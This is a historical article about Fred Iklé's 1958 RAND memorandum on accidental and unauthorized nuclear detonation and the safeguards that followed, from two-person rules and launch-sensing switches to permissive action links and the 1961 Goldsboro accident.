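# Fred Iklé's 1958 RAND Study of Accidental and Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation

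## How American nuclear weapons were kept safe before the study

*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* is a research memorandum that the sociologist Fred Charles Iklé wrote for the United States Air Force at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He completed it on 15 October 1958. It examines how a nuclear weapon might explode without an order from anyone authorized to use it. An accidental detonation is unintended and might result from an aircraft crash, a fire, a failed part or a handler's mistake. An unauthorized detonation is one that somebody causes on purpose without a valid order. No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated in either way. Iklé proposed several safeguards, including locks on the weapons themselves. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"*, describe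 the memorandum as a key document in the history of nuclear safety.

Iklé was writing just after a change in weapon design had removed the protection the United States had relied on since 1945. The fullest account of that change is an internal history of safety work at Sandia, the Albuquerque laboratory responsible for the electrical and mechanical parts of American nuclear weapons. William Stevens, an engineer who joined Sandia in 1957, finished the history in 2001. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that presses for the release of government records, obtained it through a freedom-of-information request. It is part documentary history and part memoir, since Stevens took part in several of the events and learned of others from colleagues.

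### The core kept apart

A typical bomb of the late 1940s used a large ball of chemical high explosive to crush a small core of plutonium or enriched uranium. Without the core, the bomb could burn, or its explosive could go off and kill anyone nearby, but it could not produce a nuclear explosion. Crews therefore stored the core separately and inserted it in the bomb bay only after take-off, on the way to a target.

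The separation was institutional as well as physical. The cores belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, and the armed forces could have them only after the President ordered the commission's chairman to release them. At each storage site, a commission employee of modest rank was stationed on the military base and held the cores. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes this control as absolute rather than a matter of probability, except in the case of a deliberate act, and even then the culprit would first have had to get the core out of civilian hands.

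The list of accidents in Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) begins with four in 1950, one bomb jettisoned near Puget Sound and three bomber crashes. The high explosive detonated in at least two of the crashes. Weaver points out in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that, with their cores removed, the weapons of those years posed no risk of a nuclear explosion.

In the 1940s, preparing a bomb for a strike took highly trained crews many hours, and the Air Force expected to have that time. In the early 1950s engineers cut the preparation to a few hours or less by fitting bombs with a mechanism that carried the core and pushed it into place during flight. The core now travelled inside the weapon, though still outside the explosive, and Stevens rates the protection in that state as high but no longer absolute. An entry in the accident list illustrates the smaller margin of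 safety. In January 1958, a B-47 bomber's landing gear failed while the aircraft was taxiing at an overseas base. The weapon burned and the core melted in its insertion mechanism, but there was no detonation.

### Sealed pits, alert and dispersal

In the mid-1950s, designers stopped keeping the nuclear material separate from the high explosive. They turned to sealed-pit weapons, in which the nuclear material is permanently enclosed inside the explosive at the factory, because the new design used scarce material more efficiently. The first sealed-pit warhead, the W25, entered production around the beginning of 1957.

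The batteries changed at the same time. Earlier ones lasted less than a month once charged, so crews installed them only when preparing for a strike. Sandia replaced them with batteries that could lie inert inside the weapon for years. Engineers called the result a "wooden bomb" because soldiers could in principle store it with no more care than a plank. But a weapon stored with its core and power supply inside always contained everything it needed to explode. Stevens observes that there was no longer a clear line between a weapon's peacetime and wartime condition.

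As Soviet delivery systems improved, American commanders could expect less warning before an attack, so they kept part of the stockpile ready for use within minutes. By 1958 Strategic Air Command, which operated the long-range bombers, had aircraft on ground alert. Weapons were also being kept in more places. Three national stockpile sites opened between 1949 and 1952. From late 1954 the government authorized further storage sites run by the armed forces, and deployments to Europe and the Pacific followed. More people were now handling a larger number of weapons, and civilian custodians could not withhold the core from a weapon that had been built with it sealed inside.

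Leaving the core out of a weapon had ruled out a nuclear explosion. According to Sandia Corporation, two "secondary methods" remained, which only reduced the chance of one. Designers tried to ensure that an explosion starting at a single point in the high explosive, as a crash might cause, would give no significant nuclear yield. They also put switches in the arming circuits to keep electrical power from the detonators until the proper moment.

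Before 1958 there was no formal system for reporting nuclear weapon accidents, and engineers knew little about how they unfolded. When Carl Carlson, a Sandia supervisor, began to review past accidents in 1957, he found little data, no deep understanding of what had happened, and no channel through which Sandia would hear of new ones. There were accidents to study, including two in 1957. In May, a crew member in the bomb bay of a B-36 over New Mexico touched an exposed release cable, and the bomb fell and its high explosive detonated. In October, a B-47 crashed on take-off in Florida and its weapon burned for four hours.

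### Always and never

Every safeguard of the new kind ran into what Weaver, following the political scientist Peter Feaver, calls the "Always/Never" problem. A nuclear weapon must always work when the President orders its use and must never work otherwise. These demands conflict in the weapon's circuitry. A switch added to block accidental signals can stick during a real strike and leave the bomb a dud. Duplicating a part makes the weapon more likely to fire when ordered, but may also create another way for it to fire by mistake.

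For the first decade, making sure that nuclear weapons would work when used took priority over preventing accidental detonation. When there was material for only a handful of bombs, the Los Alamos laboratory aimed for fewer than one failure in 50,000 uses. A committee relaxed the goal to one in a hundred in the early 1950s, as the stockpile grew. Requirements limiting the chance of an accidental explosion came later. For the earliest sealed-pit weapons, they ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000, according to a 1974 review that Stevens cites.

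Delivery dates also put pressure on safety. Del Olson, who worked on a bomb project at Sandia in the mid-1950s, recalled reporting a problem with a safety switch that threatened the schedule. The vice president for development told him, as Stevens paraphrases it, that some loss of safety would be acceptable but a delay would not. Olson's team repaired the switch in time. The story rests on a participant's memory, but it fits Stevens's observation that the engineers who discussed safety philosophy in 1955 also had to finish the weapons.

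### Setting an acceptable risk

If no design could bring the chance of an accident to zero, someone had to decide what chance was acceptable. In 1955 an Army office at Fort Bliss, Texas, tried to do so in a report called *Acceptable Military Risks from Accidental Detonation of Atomic Weapons*. No copy has surfaced publicly; the cryptographer Martin Hellman appealed for one in a post for the Federation of American Scientists. The report's method and figures survive in *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons*, issued on 1 October 1957 by the field command of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the joint military body that looked after nuclear weapons. Later writers often call this second report a Sandia study because the field command was at Sandia Base.

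The Army's analysts listed the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years and gave each an equivalent nuclear yield based on the deaths and property damage it caused. They then plotted how often disasters of each size occurred. They inferred that because the nation had survived these disasters, it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. They proposed accepting accidents at roughly the historical disaster rate in wartime and about a tenth of that rate in peacetime. Yields are measured in kilotons and megatons, the explosive force of a thousand and a million tons of TNT.

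| Yield of the weapon | Acceptable accidental explosions per year in peacetime | Equivalent to one in |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 1–10 megatons | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | 3,300 years |
| 10–100 kilotons | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 1–10 kilotons | 0.008 | 125 years |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 0.05 | 20 years |

These rates apply to the whole stockpile in each class. Together, they allow about one accidental nuclear explosion every 17 years, almost always of a small weapon. The journalist Eric Schlosser popularized two of the figures in *Command and Control* (2013), giving them as one in 100,000 a year for a hydrogen bomb and one in 125 for an atomic bomb. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman traced them to the first and fifth rows.

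The 1957 report used the rates to set a target for each weapon of less than a one in 10,000,000 chance of accidental detonation, from all causes, over its life in the stockpile. If the target led to a "militarily unusable" weapon, the report allowed a risk of one in 50,000 for a weapon in a ready condition, including one already loaded on an aircraft, or one in 10,000 for yields under 10 kilotons. For the larger weapons, this was 200 times the risk allowed by the original target, and it applied to the weapons whose numbers the alert was increasing. With a thousand of them at one in 50,000, there would be a 2 per cent chance that one exploded during its service life.

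None of this was settled policy. According to a notice at the front, the report did not have the commander's approval and was offered "only for the exchange and stimulation of ideas". Its author called the Army's figures debatable. He wrote that people tend to accept an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would probably blame the military and the scientists for a nuclear accident, and the political reaction might cripple the weapons programme. He also saw that a nuclear accident, unlike a tornado, might look like an enemy attack and set off retaliation, a risk that a count of deaths and damaged buildings does not include.

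The arithmetic is also less reliable than its decimal places suggest. Hellman assumed about 500 American deaths a year from natural disasters and calculated that the top row makes sense only if one very large explosion would kill 50 million people, which he thought absurd. He seems to have overlooked the tenfold reduction for peacetime, which lowers the figure to 5 million. His broader complaint about loose work is still fair, especially for the report's treatment of human error. Its author assumed that human error would cause about ten times as many premature detonations as failing components, and admitted that this was based on "educated guesses".

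The method was least suited to deliberate acts. The 1957 target nominally covered sabotage, but data on fifty years of floods and tornadoes could not show how often a person with access to a bomb might decide to set it off. Stevens came to think that planners could not meaningfully assign a probability to unauthorized use and had to work from particular threats instead.

### The reviews of 1957 and the warning of January 1958

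Early in 1957 Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, visited Sandia, which he had headed until 1953, and heard about the weapons in development. He was reportedly troubled by the sealed-pit W25, which the Air Force planned to use as the warhead of an air-defence missile carried by fighter aircraft. His concern led to the creation on 8 February of a board of military officers under a Navy captain, William Klee. The Klee Committee examined 14 projects for sealed-pit weapons and reported on 25 March with 18 recommendations, some of which called for fundamental changes to Sandia's designs.

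Some at Sandia complained of "nit-picking" and "incredible what-iffing", but the laboratory spent a year working out remedies with Los Alamos and Livermore, the two nuclear design laboratories. In July Quarles, by then Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a broader study of how to make future weapons safer, which was assigned to Carlson.

Within two months of the Klee report, the Air Force had also set up a standing safety organization at Kirtland Air Force Base, next to Sandia. Its reviewing body, later known as the Nuclear Weapon System Safety Group, consisted of officers from the commands that would fly, move and store the weapons, and Olson, a voting member from Sandia. Unlike earlier reviewers, they did not have to deliver the weapons they were judging. The group issued 13 reports in its first year.

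In January 1958 the group reviewed a warhead for the first American long-range ballistic missiles. Stevens, eight months into his job, gave the briefing. Sandia's engineers regarded the warhead as inert until a missile carrying it was in flight, and had dropped one safety switch as unnecessary. The officers were concerned about deliberate detonation. They had their secretary insert a standard paragraph, which Stevens reproduces, warning that this warhead, "like all other warheads investigated", was open to sabotage, and that someone who understood it and had a little time alone with it could detonate it at full power. The group therefore concluded that "the physical security system is the primary deterrent to intentional detonation".

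That meant fences and guards, which keep strangers out but do much less about a technician or an airman whose duties take him inside the fence. Sandia's designers disliked relying on guards and immediately began adapting a switch that would sense whether a missile had really been launched. The danger of the knowledgeable insider was therefore recorded in Air Force files nine months before Iklé finished his memorandum, and engineers were already working on a partial solution.

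### A sociologist at RAND

The Air Force could also send such a problem to RAND. It had started Project RAND in 1946, while still part of the Army, to buy long-range research from civilians. From 1948, the independent RAND Corporation did the research under contract, with a staff that included social scientists as well as engineers and mathematicians.

Iklé was one of them. Born in Switzerland in 1924, he had earned a doctorate in sociology at the University of Chicago and become known for his research on how bombing affects cities. His book *The Social Impact of Bomb Destruction* (1958) used the experience of the Second World War to work out how survivors of a nuclear attack would find housing, food and jobs. He came to weapon safety from this research rather than from circuit design, though he was in touch with Carlson at Sandia while both men were writing.

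Decades later, Iklé described the problem more starkly than the engineers had. In a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces, he wrote that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon. "One man alone could have triggered an unauthorized nuclear detonation," he wrote. His date is too early, since the first coded locks arrived only in the 1960s, but his account of the lone airman matches what the safety group wrote in January 1958.

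## What the 1958 memorandum argued

*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) examined other dangers besides the lone insider. Iklé based his proposals for locks and sensors on a broader argument about how likely a detonation was and how anyone could know.

Iklé had two collaborators, the statistician Albert Madansky and the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson. Madansky was in his early twenties and received his doctorate from the University of Chicago in 1958. His responsibility for the probabilities is well attested. The *Albert Madansky Professor Emeritus Obituary* from Chicago Booth, the business school where he later taught, credits him with writing the roughly 200-page report. This overstates his role, since RAND issued the report under Iklé's name. Aronson's contribution is less clear, but his profession suggests he probably supplied the material on mental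 disorder.

RAND issued the memorandum as a secret document. The Ronald Reagan Library later released a copy, parts of which are still blacked out. Much of what is known about the memorandum's influence and emphasis therefore comes from people who worked on the same problem. Stevens, who was at Sandia when Iklé visited to examine safety hardware under development, describes the recommendations from an engineer's point of view. Schlosser gives a longer summary for general readers in *Command and Control*.

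### Three routes to a detonation

A weapon could explode without an order because equipment failed, someone made a mistake, or someone set it off deliberately. Weapon designers were most familiar with equipment failure. For instance, a fire might melt the insulation between two wires and let current into a circuit that should have been dead.

A very small mistake could arm a bomb. Bomber crews armed their weapons through a control box called the T-249, which almost every nuclear-capable aircraft carried. Carlson's review at Sandia, under way while Iklé was writing, identified two faults in it. A crew member could arm a bomb with two simple switch movements, and nobody could make an armed bomb safe again without turning a power switch back on.

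Stevens also repeats a story from John Foster, a director of the Livermore laboratory, who saw a technician at a military site probing a warhead's electrical connector with a meter, apparently to check that a circuit was unbroken. Nobody had authorized the test, and such a meter sends a small current through whatever it measures. If the warhead had exploded, the detonation would have been accidental, even though the technician was breaking the rules on purpose. Screening for saboteurs probably would not have caught him, and more reliable components probably would not have removed the danger.

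In Stevens's judgement, the deliberate route troubled Iklé most. It was also the hardest to estimate, because nobody had yet tried it.

### Why a clean record proved little

According to Schlosser, Iklé warned that the United States' safety record with nuclear weapons gave little reason for confidence about the future. By October 1958 the country had stored, moved and flown the weapons for thirteen years without an unintended nuclear explosion.

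Estimating a risk by counting past events gives zero when there have been none, so Madansky used Bayesian statistics. In this method, the analyst starts with several possible values for the risk, weights each using other knowledge, and revises the weights as evidence arrives. Madansky drew that other knowledge from engineering. James Schrager, a colleague of his, told Chicago Booth that Madansky went through the bomb part by part, looking for places where an incident might begin.

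A calculation with illustrative figures, which do not come from the memorandum, shows why the record was such weak evidence. If each handling of a weapon has an independent probability *p* of causing a detonation, the probability of getting through *n* handlings safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. If *p* is one in a million, the probability of no detonation is 90 per cent over 100,000 handlings but only 37 per cent over a million. An air force could therefore have a spotless record over its first 100,000 handlings and still be more likely than not to suffer a detonation in the next million.

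The Bayesian version of the argument concerns how far the clean record should change an analyst's mind. Suppose the analyst considers two possible risks per handling, one in a million and one in a hundred million, and at first thinks them equally likely. A run of 100,000 safe handlings is likely under either risk, so it barely helps the analyst choose between them. The probability assigned to the higher risk falls from 50 per cent to about 48, and is still 27 per cent after a million safe handlings. Yet over a further million handlings, the higher risk implies a 63 per cent chance of a detonation, compared with 1 per cent for the lower.

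By the same reasoning, the targets that military planners had set a year earlier would be hard to confirm from experience alone. As a rule of thumb, if *n* trials produce no failures, one can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*. The 1957 report on acceptable risk called for each weapon to have less than a one in 10,000,000 chance of exploding accidentally during its service life. Confirming that from experience would require about 30 million weapons to complete their service without a detonation, and the United States has built roughly 70,000.

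The record also came mostly from bombs that crews stored separately from their cores. Only experience with sealed-pit weapons bore directly on the new risk, and in 1958 there was less than two years of it.

Opportunities for something to go wrong were increasing fast. The American stockpile grew from about 2,400 weapons in 1955 to about 18,600 in 1960. If crews had handled each weapon as often as before, designers would have had to make every weapon nearly eight times safer to keep the total risk the same. But crews on alert handled their weapons more often, in aircraft that were fuelled and ready to take off.

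This shows only that a high risk in 1958 was compatible with a clean record, not that the risk was high. The case for action therefore had to rest on what engineers knew about particular faults and on accidents that had stopped short of a nuclear explosion. The record is still clean, though Weaver and Rowan both point to close calls in *A Perfect Record* (2015). Several more decades without a detonation should lower anyone's estimate of the risk, but weapons and procedures have changed so much that we cannot infer from the later record how dangerous the weapons of 1958 were.

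Popular retellings often credit the statistics to L. J. Savage, a leading advocate of Bayesian methods, and some add a calculation of how much the estimated risk rose. The numbers in these calculations are invented, because the real inputs were classified. At least one version also calculates the chance of a nuclear explosion given that a serious accident has happened, then presents it as the annual chance of an explosion.

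### The insider

Deliberate acts needed separate treatment because an intelligent person can defeat protections that work well against chance. Suppose three switches separate a battery from the detonators, and a fault closes each of them once in a thousand accidents. If the faults are independent, all three will close once in a billion accidents. But a technician with the wiring diagram can close all three in an afternoon. A fourth switch of the same kind would make it a thousand times less likely that all the switches close by accident, but would delay the technician by only a few minutes.

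The military also could not rely on threats of punishment. In the memoir passage quoted by Isegoria, Iklé wrote that deterrence "cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman". Someone in the grip of a delusion may not care what happens to him afterwards, or may believe that he is saving the country. Screening might catch him, but a saboteur with political motives may be mentally stable and pass any psychiatric examination. Stopping the saboteur requires a physical obstacle that remains even after everyone has decided to trust him.

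Risk rose with the number of people who had access to weapons, just as it rose with the number of handlings. If 100,000 people had access and each had a one in a million chance per year of attempting a detonation, the chance of at least one attempt each year would be about 10 per cent. These figures, too, are only illustrative.

Part of the argument can be checked against later personnel records. Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, studied the Defense Department's programme for certifying people who work with nuclear weapons. The programme covered somewhat more than 100,000 people, and according to figures in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986), commanders removed around 5,000 of them in a typical year between 1975 and 1984. Drug abuse was the most common reason, and psychiatric problems accounted for a smaller share.

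Those removals support Iklé's premise that a large nuclear workforce will always contain some unreliable people, even after screening. They are much weaker evidence that any of these people would try to set off a weapon. Most of those who lost their certification had used drugs, neglected their duties or got into other ordinary trouble, and a high removal rate may partly reflect attentive commanders. The figures also come from a period of heavy drug use in the American forces, some twenty years after the memorandum. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, did not think screening was enough and called for both stable personnel and effective safeguards on use, in new nuclear states as well as in the major powers.

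### Locks, sensors and people

Stevens credits Iklé with recommending "some form of lock" sealed inside the warhead, and calls this perhaps the first conception of what became the permissive action link. The lock's position was important because someone with tools can cut a padlock off a storage rack or a cable, but to reach a lock inside the warhead he would have to take apart the weapon he hoped to use.

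In the Sandia report, Carlson suggested a simpler version of the same idea, a locked cap over the connector that carries electrical signals to a warhead. Carlson intended it for weapons whose flight was too gentle to activate an environmental sensing device. Such a device can easily detect a missile's acceleration, but a nuclear demolition charge never flies because soldiers carry it into place by hand.

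Iklé also favoured the sensing devices, which respond to physical conditions such as acceleration. Wellerstein and Kelly mistakenly describe them as detecting whether use of the weapon has been "formally authorized". A sensor of this type would block the technician with the meter and most people tampering with a warhead on the ground. But if a crew launched a missile without an order, the missile would accelerate normally and the switch would close. A lock could stop that crew unless they already had the combination.

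Iklé wanted closer attention to the reliability of anyone in a critical position around the weapons. An obituary of Madansky posted by the synagogue Tifereth Israel says the report also recommended requiring at least two people to approve a launch. The obituary is imprecise, however, dating the work to 1959 and using the name "Permissive Action Links", which nobody had coined in 1958. Stevens mentions the lock, the personnel measures and Iklé's support for further hardware research at the laboratories in his summary, but not a two-person requirement.

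The measures cover different dangers, and each leaves a gap:

| Measure | What it can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing device | Stray or deliberate signals to a warhead on the ground | A crew that launches the weapon without an order |
| Lock inside the warhead | Anyone who lacks the combination, including the crew | Someone who has both the weapon and the combination |
| Screening and observation | People whose disorder or misconduct shows | A stable person with a hidden motive |
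| A second person | Someone acting alone, and some mistakes | Two people acting together |

Abrams's figures give a rough idea of how much a second person helps. If one handler in 20 were unreliable and commanders paired handlers at random, both would be unreliable in one pair out of 400. The real improvement would be smaller, because drug use and poor discipline tend to spread within a unit.

The strongest engineering objection to a lock was that it might jam. Livermore was already trying to build mechanical safety devices into its warheads, and Stevens recounts that a physicist designed the first one in a hurry. Its developers tested it in ordinary air, but the sealed warhead contained no oxygen, which changed how the sliding metal surfaces behaved. Friction increased until the spring-driven motor could no longer turn the mechanism, leaving it in doubt whether the warheads would detonate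 when intended. Inspectors discovered the fault only after the warheads had entered the stockpile, and the Navy had to wait for a costly repair to its weapons. Any lock sealed inside a warhead would run the same risk of jamming, and commanders would also have to get the combination to the right people during an attack.

### Whether one explosion could start a war

A single accidental explosion could kill a great many people, but part of the alarm in the late 1950s came from the fear that a government might mistake it for the start of an attack and retaliate. The 1957 report on acceptable risk had raised this possibility without working out how it would happen.

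In September 1960, Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had been on RAND's senior staff, published *Meteors, Mischief, and War* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and *Air Force Magazine* then reprinted it. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* observed that although many people worried about accidental war, few had traced a complete path from an accident to a war. Novelists had made some of the most careful attempts, among them Peter George in *Red Alert*, in which an unbalanced American general sends his bombers against the Soviet Union.

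Schelling's main point was that an accident can lead to war only by affecting someone's decision to fight. A leader who believes that his missiles and bombers will be destroyed within minutes has a strong reason to act on ambiguous evidence, while one whose forces can survive a first blow can wait to find out what has happened. Schelling therefore wanted forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

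His objection weakens the claim that any stray explosion would probably lead to war. Outside a crisis, a single explosion at an American air base would be an odd way for the Soviet Union to begin an attack, since it would alert every other base and destroy almost none of the American force. During a crisis, with bombers already in the air and communications failing, the same explosion might look much more like an attack. The chance of war from a stray explosion is the chance of a detonation multiplied by the chance that leaders respond to it with an attack. Iklé's locks would reduce the first and Schelling's survivable forces the second, so there was no need to choose between them.

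Analysts have had little success estimating the second number. A much later RAND paper used simple fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of events that lead to a failure, to trace three pathways to inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. It found that the United States still had no consistently used method for assessing the risk.

In 1959, before Schelling's article appeared, Iklé and J. E. Hill wrote a second RAND memorandum, *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* (RM-2364). Its catalogue description mentions political and policy consequences as well as military ones. It also includes a danger separate from mistaken retaliation, in which an enemy sets off a weapon and makes the explosion look like an American accident. The motive is clearest overseas, where an apparent accident might turn a host country against American bases without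 a war. Such a deception would also complicate the advice to wait for the facts, because an accident, an unauthorized act and an enemy's imitation of either might look the same for some time.

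## What the study changed: two-person control, screening and locks

Iklé believed that the Air Force had done everything he recommended. In the memoir passage that Isegoria posted in 2005, he recalled recommending that two people always be in charge of critical controls and that weapons and missiles have coded locks. RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon. General Curtis LeMay, then the Air Force's second-ranking officer, heard about the study and, Iklé wrote, "commanded a blizzard of actions to implement every one of the recommendations".

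Stevens gives the study a smaller role. He credits it with drawing national attention to the risk, helping to make personnel screening a formal programme, and providing "perhaps the first conceptualization" of a permissive action link (PAL). But he traces the thinking behind the two-person rule to Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings of the Air Force.

Iklé was recalling his own success nearly half a century later, and Stevens was writing about his own laboratory. Iklé does not date or quote LeMay's orders, so the best way to test his account is to trace the history of each safeguard separately.

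### Two people, and the right people

Rawlings represented the Air Force's logistics command on the early safety study groups at Kirtland. According to Del Olson, who sat with him as Sandia's member, Rawlings realized that hardware alone could not make the weapons safe enough, and that the disciplined behaviour of their handlers had to count as part of the safety system. Olson also credited him with the idea of "positive measures", meaning devices or procedures that actively control what can happen to a weapon.

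Stevens calls this thinking crucial to both the human reliability program and the two-person rule, so he credits both Rawlings and Iklé with a part in the screening. The two claims can both be true. Rawlings could persuade the officers who reviewed Air Force weapons that people mattered, but commanders also needed to know whom to remove, and Iklé's study could help with that because it had a psychiatrist on its staff.

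Strategic Air Command had a two-person rule within months of the memorandum. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes a letter of 27 February 1959 from General Thomas Power, who had succeeded LeMay as head of the command. Power considered an accidental detonation "extremely remote", partly because of the "Two-Man Policy". The timing fits Iklé's story, since LeMay could have imposed such a rule on his old command in four months. It fits Rawlings's claim equally well, because Power described an existing policy without saying when it began.

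The rule did not immediately cover every weapon. In an October 1961 report, Sandia was still recommending that no one have access to a weapon alone, according to the National Security Archive. Stevens, who finished the report after Olson moved to Washington, added a warning that training manuals described the weapons' circuits in enough detail for a hostile reader to learn how to misuse the weapons.

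Engineers also built the two-person principle into aircraft. After Carlson criticized the T-249 control box, Sandia redesigned it and proposed a second switch elsewhere in the cockpit, which a second crew member had to operate. The two switches were wired in series, so current could reach the bomb only when both were closed. Strategic Air Command began fitting this "War-Peace Switch" in 1959. Stevens credits the idea to Sandia and ties it to Carlson's work rather than Iklé's.

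### Switches that sense a launch

The environmental sensing devices (ESDs) that Iklé favoured are switches that stay open in a warhead's arming circuit until a physical force closes them. Sandia started putting them into missile warheads months before he finished writing. Don Cotter, a Sandia manager, had argued for a similar switch in bombs since about 1955. After the Air Force safety group's warning of January 1958, Bob Peurifoy told Stevens, whom he supervised, to get a prototype from a bomb project. They put two into the warhead, one in each channel of an arming line.

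The first plan was for the switches to close as the warhead slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. The Army's Picatinny Arsenal, which was designing the equipment to arm the warhead in flight, objected that the switches might interfere at the critical moment. Peurifoy's team reversed them to respond to the acceleration of launch instead. The Air Force had conversion kits by August 1959.

Sandia then extended the programme to all nuclear warheads bound for Europe, using one standard device for most of them. As the missile gained speed, a piston moved into a cylinder. Air flowing past the piston controlled how fast it moved, so a sustained launch could close the switch but a short jolt would not. Manufacturers had to make the piston to within 20 millionths of an inch, and Stevens lists the invention of the modern clean room among the results.

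The military services that would handle the warheads were less enthusiastic. Sandia's engineers called the devices "goofproofers", and Stevens heard that an Air Force officer had told a Sandia manager that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel. The Army never accepted that the devices were necessary.

Iklé's support for such hardware may have helped the programme win approval, but he did not start it.

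### Carlson's report and the 1960 directive

Iklé was also in touch with Carlson, whose report came out in February 1959 after about a year of negotiation among the laboratories. Both men worried about deliberate acts. Carlson wanted weapons that could withstand "gross human misconduct, sabotage, and impulsive or psychotic actions", though he thought absolute safety was impossible if the weapons were to be ready for use. Because the two studies overlapped, it is hard to tell which ideas passed from one man to the other.

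The Atomic Energy Commission's designers made little use of Carlson's locked cap for a warhead's electrical connector. In the early 1960s the Army fitted caps to Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles already in the field, and Sandia used one on a demolition charge.

The Defense Department made protection against deliberate acts a general requirement on 10 June 1960, in Directive 5030.15. Every nuclear weapon system now had to undergo safety studies, and the President had to approve the rules for operating it. The directive set four standards. There had to be positive measures to

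- keep a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear yield;
- prevent deliberate arming, launching, firing or release without war orders or a direction from competent authority;
- prevent the same actions from happening inadvertently;
- keep the weapons physically secure.

There is better evidence that the second standard came from the Air Force's safety group than that it came from Iklé. The directive largely extended the group's practices to the Army and Navy, and the group had completed about 70 studies and reviews by then. All four standards use Rawlings's phrase "positive measures", and the group had warned about deliberate detonation before Iklé did. Stevens comments that the second standard "surely pertains" to Iklé's main concern, but this is an inference about the drafters' thinking. Iklé's memorandum may have strengthened the case for the standard, but the directive would probably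 have contained something like it anyway.

The directive did not require a lock. A reviewing group could decide that guards, procedures and a second person were positive measures enough.

### How a coded switch became the PAL

The PAL grew out of a gap in Sandia's sensing programme. Demolition charges are never launched, so they have no launch acceleration to sense. Don Wilkes, a component designer at Sandia, had invented a switch that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. The pulses replaced the acceleration as a signal that was unlikely to occur by chance. At this stage nobody intended them as a secret code.

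In 1960 Cotter and his colleague Leon Smith described the switch during a routine briefing for Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos. That December, Agnew went to Europe as scientific adviser to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw the nuclear programme. The United States was assigning weapons to allied forces while promising to keep them in American custody, and the committee returned alarmed at how weak that custody was.

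The two-person rule did not reassure Congressman Chet Holifield. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) quotes from a closed session on 20 February 1961 about Jupiter missiles in Italy, which no one was supposed to be able to fire alone. Holifield pointed out that the Italians had only to hit the American officer with a blackjack "and they have got his key". The rule is a good check on a disturbed colleague, but not on an ally's soldiers who have decided to take the weapon.

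Agnew saw that Wilkes's switch could keep a weapon locked until an American authority released the code. In 1961, three high-level committees under military or Defense Department officials examined the idea, and some of their studies opposed new hardware on the grounds that ordinary security was sufficient. The armed services also objected to the original name, "Prescribed Action Link", and insisted on "Permissive". Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, gives the original first word as "Prohibited", but "Prescribed" comes from Stevens, who was at Sandia when the name changed. Bellovin agrees with Stevens about the device's purpose, writing that concern about allies was the original motivation, though the device would also stop terrorists and rogue American troops.

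In National Security Action Memorandum 160, issued on 6 June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons assigned to support NATO. He also told the laboratories to develop more advanced PALs. The Atomic Energy Commission received an extra $23 million for the work.

The first model was an electromechanical switch that crews had to unlock on the ground. It was noisy, and engineers worried that an eavesdropper might learn the code from the sound. Specialists at the National Security Agency spent about two weeks trying to pick it and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as Wilkes, was unconvinced and eventually found a way to pick it. Sandia later paid outside contractors to attack its designs and set up its own team to do the same.

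Military resistance continued after the order. In Europe the locks' batteries and chargers became unreliable, and Stevens describes "extreme resentment" among the troops. Sandia's engineers partly overcame this resentment by staying on site to help with the equipment and procedures.

### Why Sandia kept safety and use control apart

Sandia refused to combine PALs with safety switches, and even assigned the two kinds of device to separate development groups. On a circuit diagram, both are open switches between a power source and the detonators, and combining them would have saved space and money.

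The reason was that a safety switch and a use-control lock have to operate at different times. The switch protects against accidents until it closes, so it should close as late as possible, preferably after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target. The lock has to open as soon as practicable after a valid order arrives, so that the crew can proceed with the attack. If one switch did both jobs, opening the lock would also remove the protection against accidents while the weapon was still on the ground.

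The bombs later carried on alert F-4 fighters in Europe had a safety switch that needed a special signal, but the ageing F-4 could not send one in flight. The Air Force chose to bypass the switch when loading the bomb, which left one of its two main safety features disabled throughout its time on alert. Stevens argued unsuccessfully that the ground crew should send the signal only when they entered the PAL code.

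### Goldsboro

The Goldsboro accident tested only the bombs' safety switches. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about 4 megatons. Three of the eight crew members died.

The National Security Archive has published Sandia's reports on both bombs. As the aircraft broke up, it pulled the safing pins from the first bomb, much as a crew would have done on a real mission. The bomb's parachute opened, and it went through its normal arming sequence on the way down. It did not detonate because its arm/safe switch was in the safe position. The second bomb's parachute failed to open, so its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned its switch to the armed position but also damaged the contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to explode.

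A sensor designed to detect a normal delivery would probably have done little to keep the first bomb from detonating, because the bomb fell almost exactly as it would have in a normal delivery. A lock might have been another barrier if the crew had kept it closed, but there were no permissive action links (PALs) in 1961.

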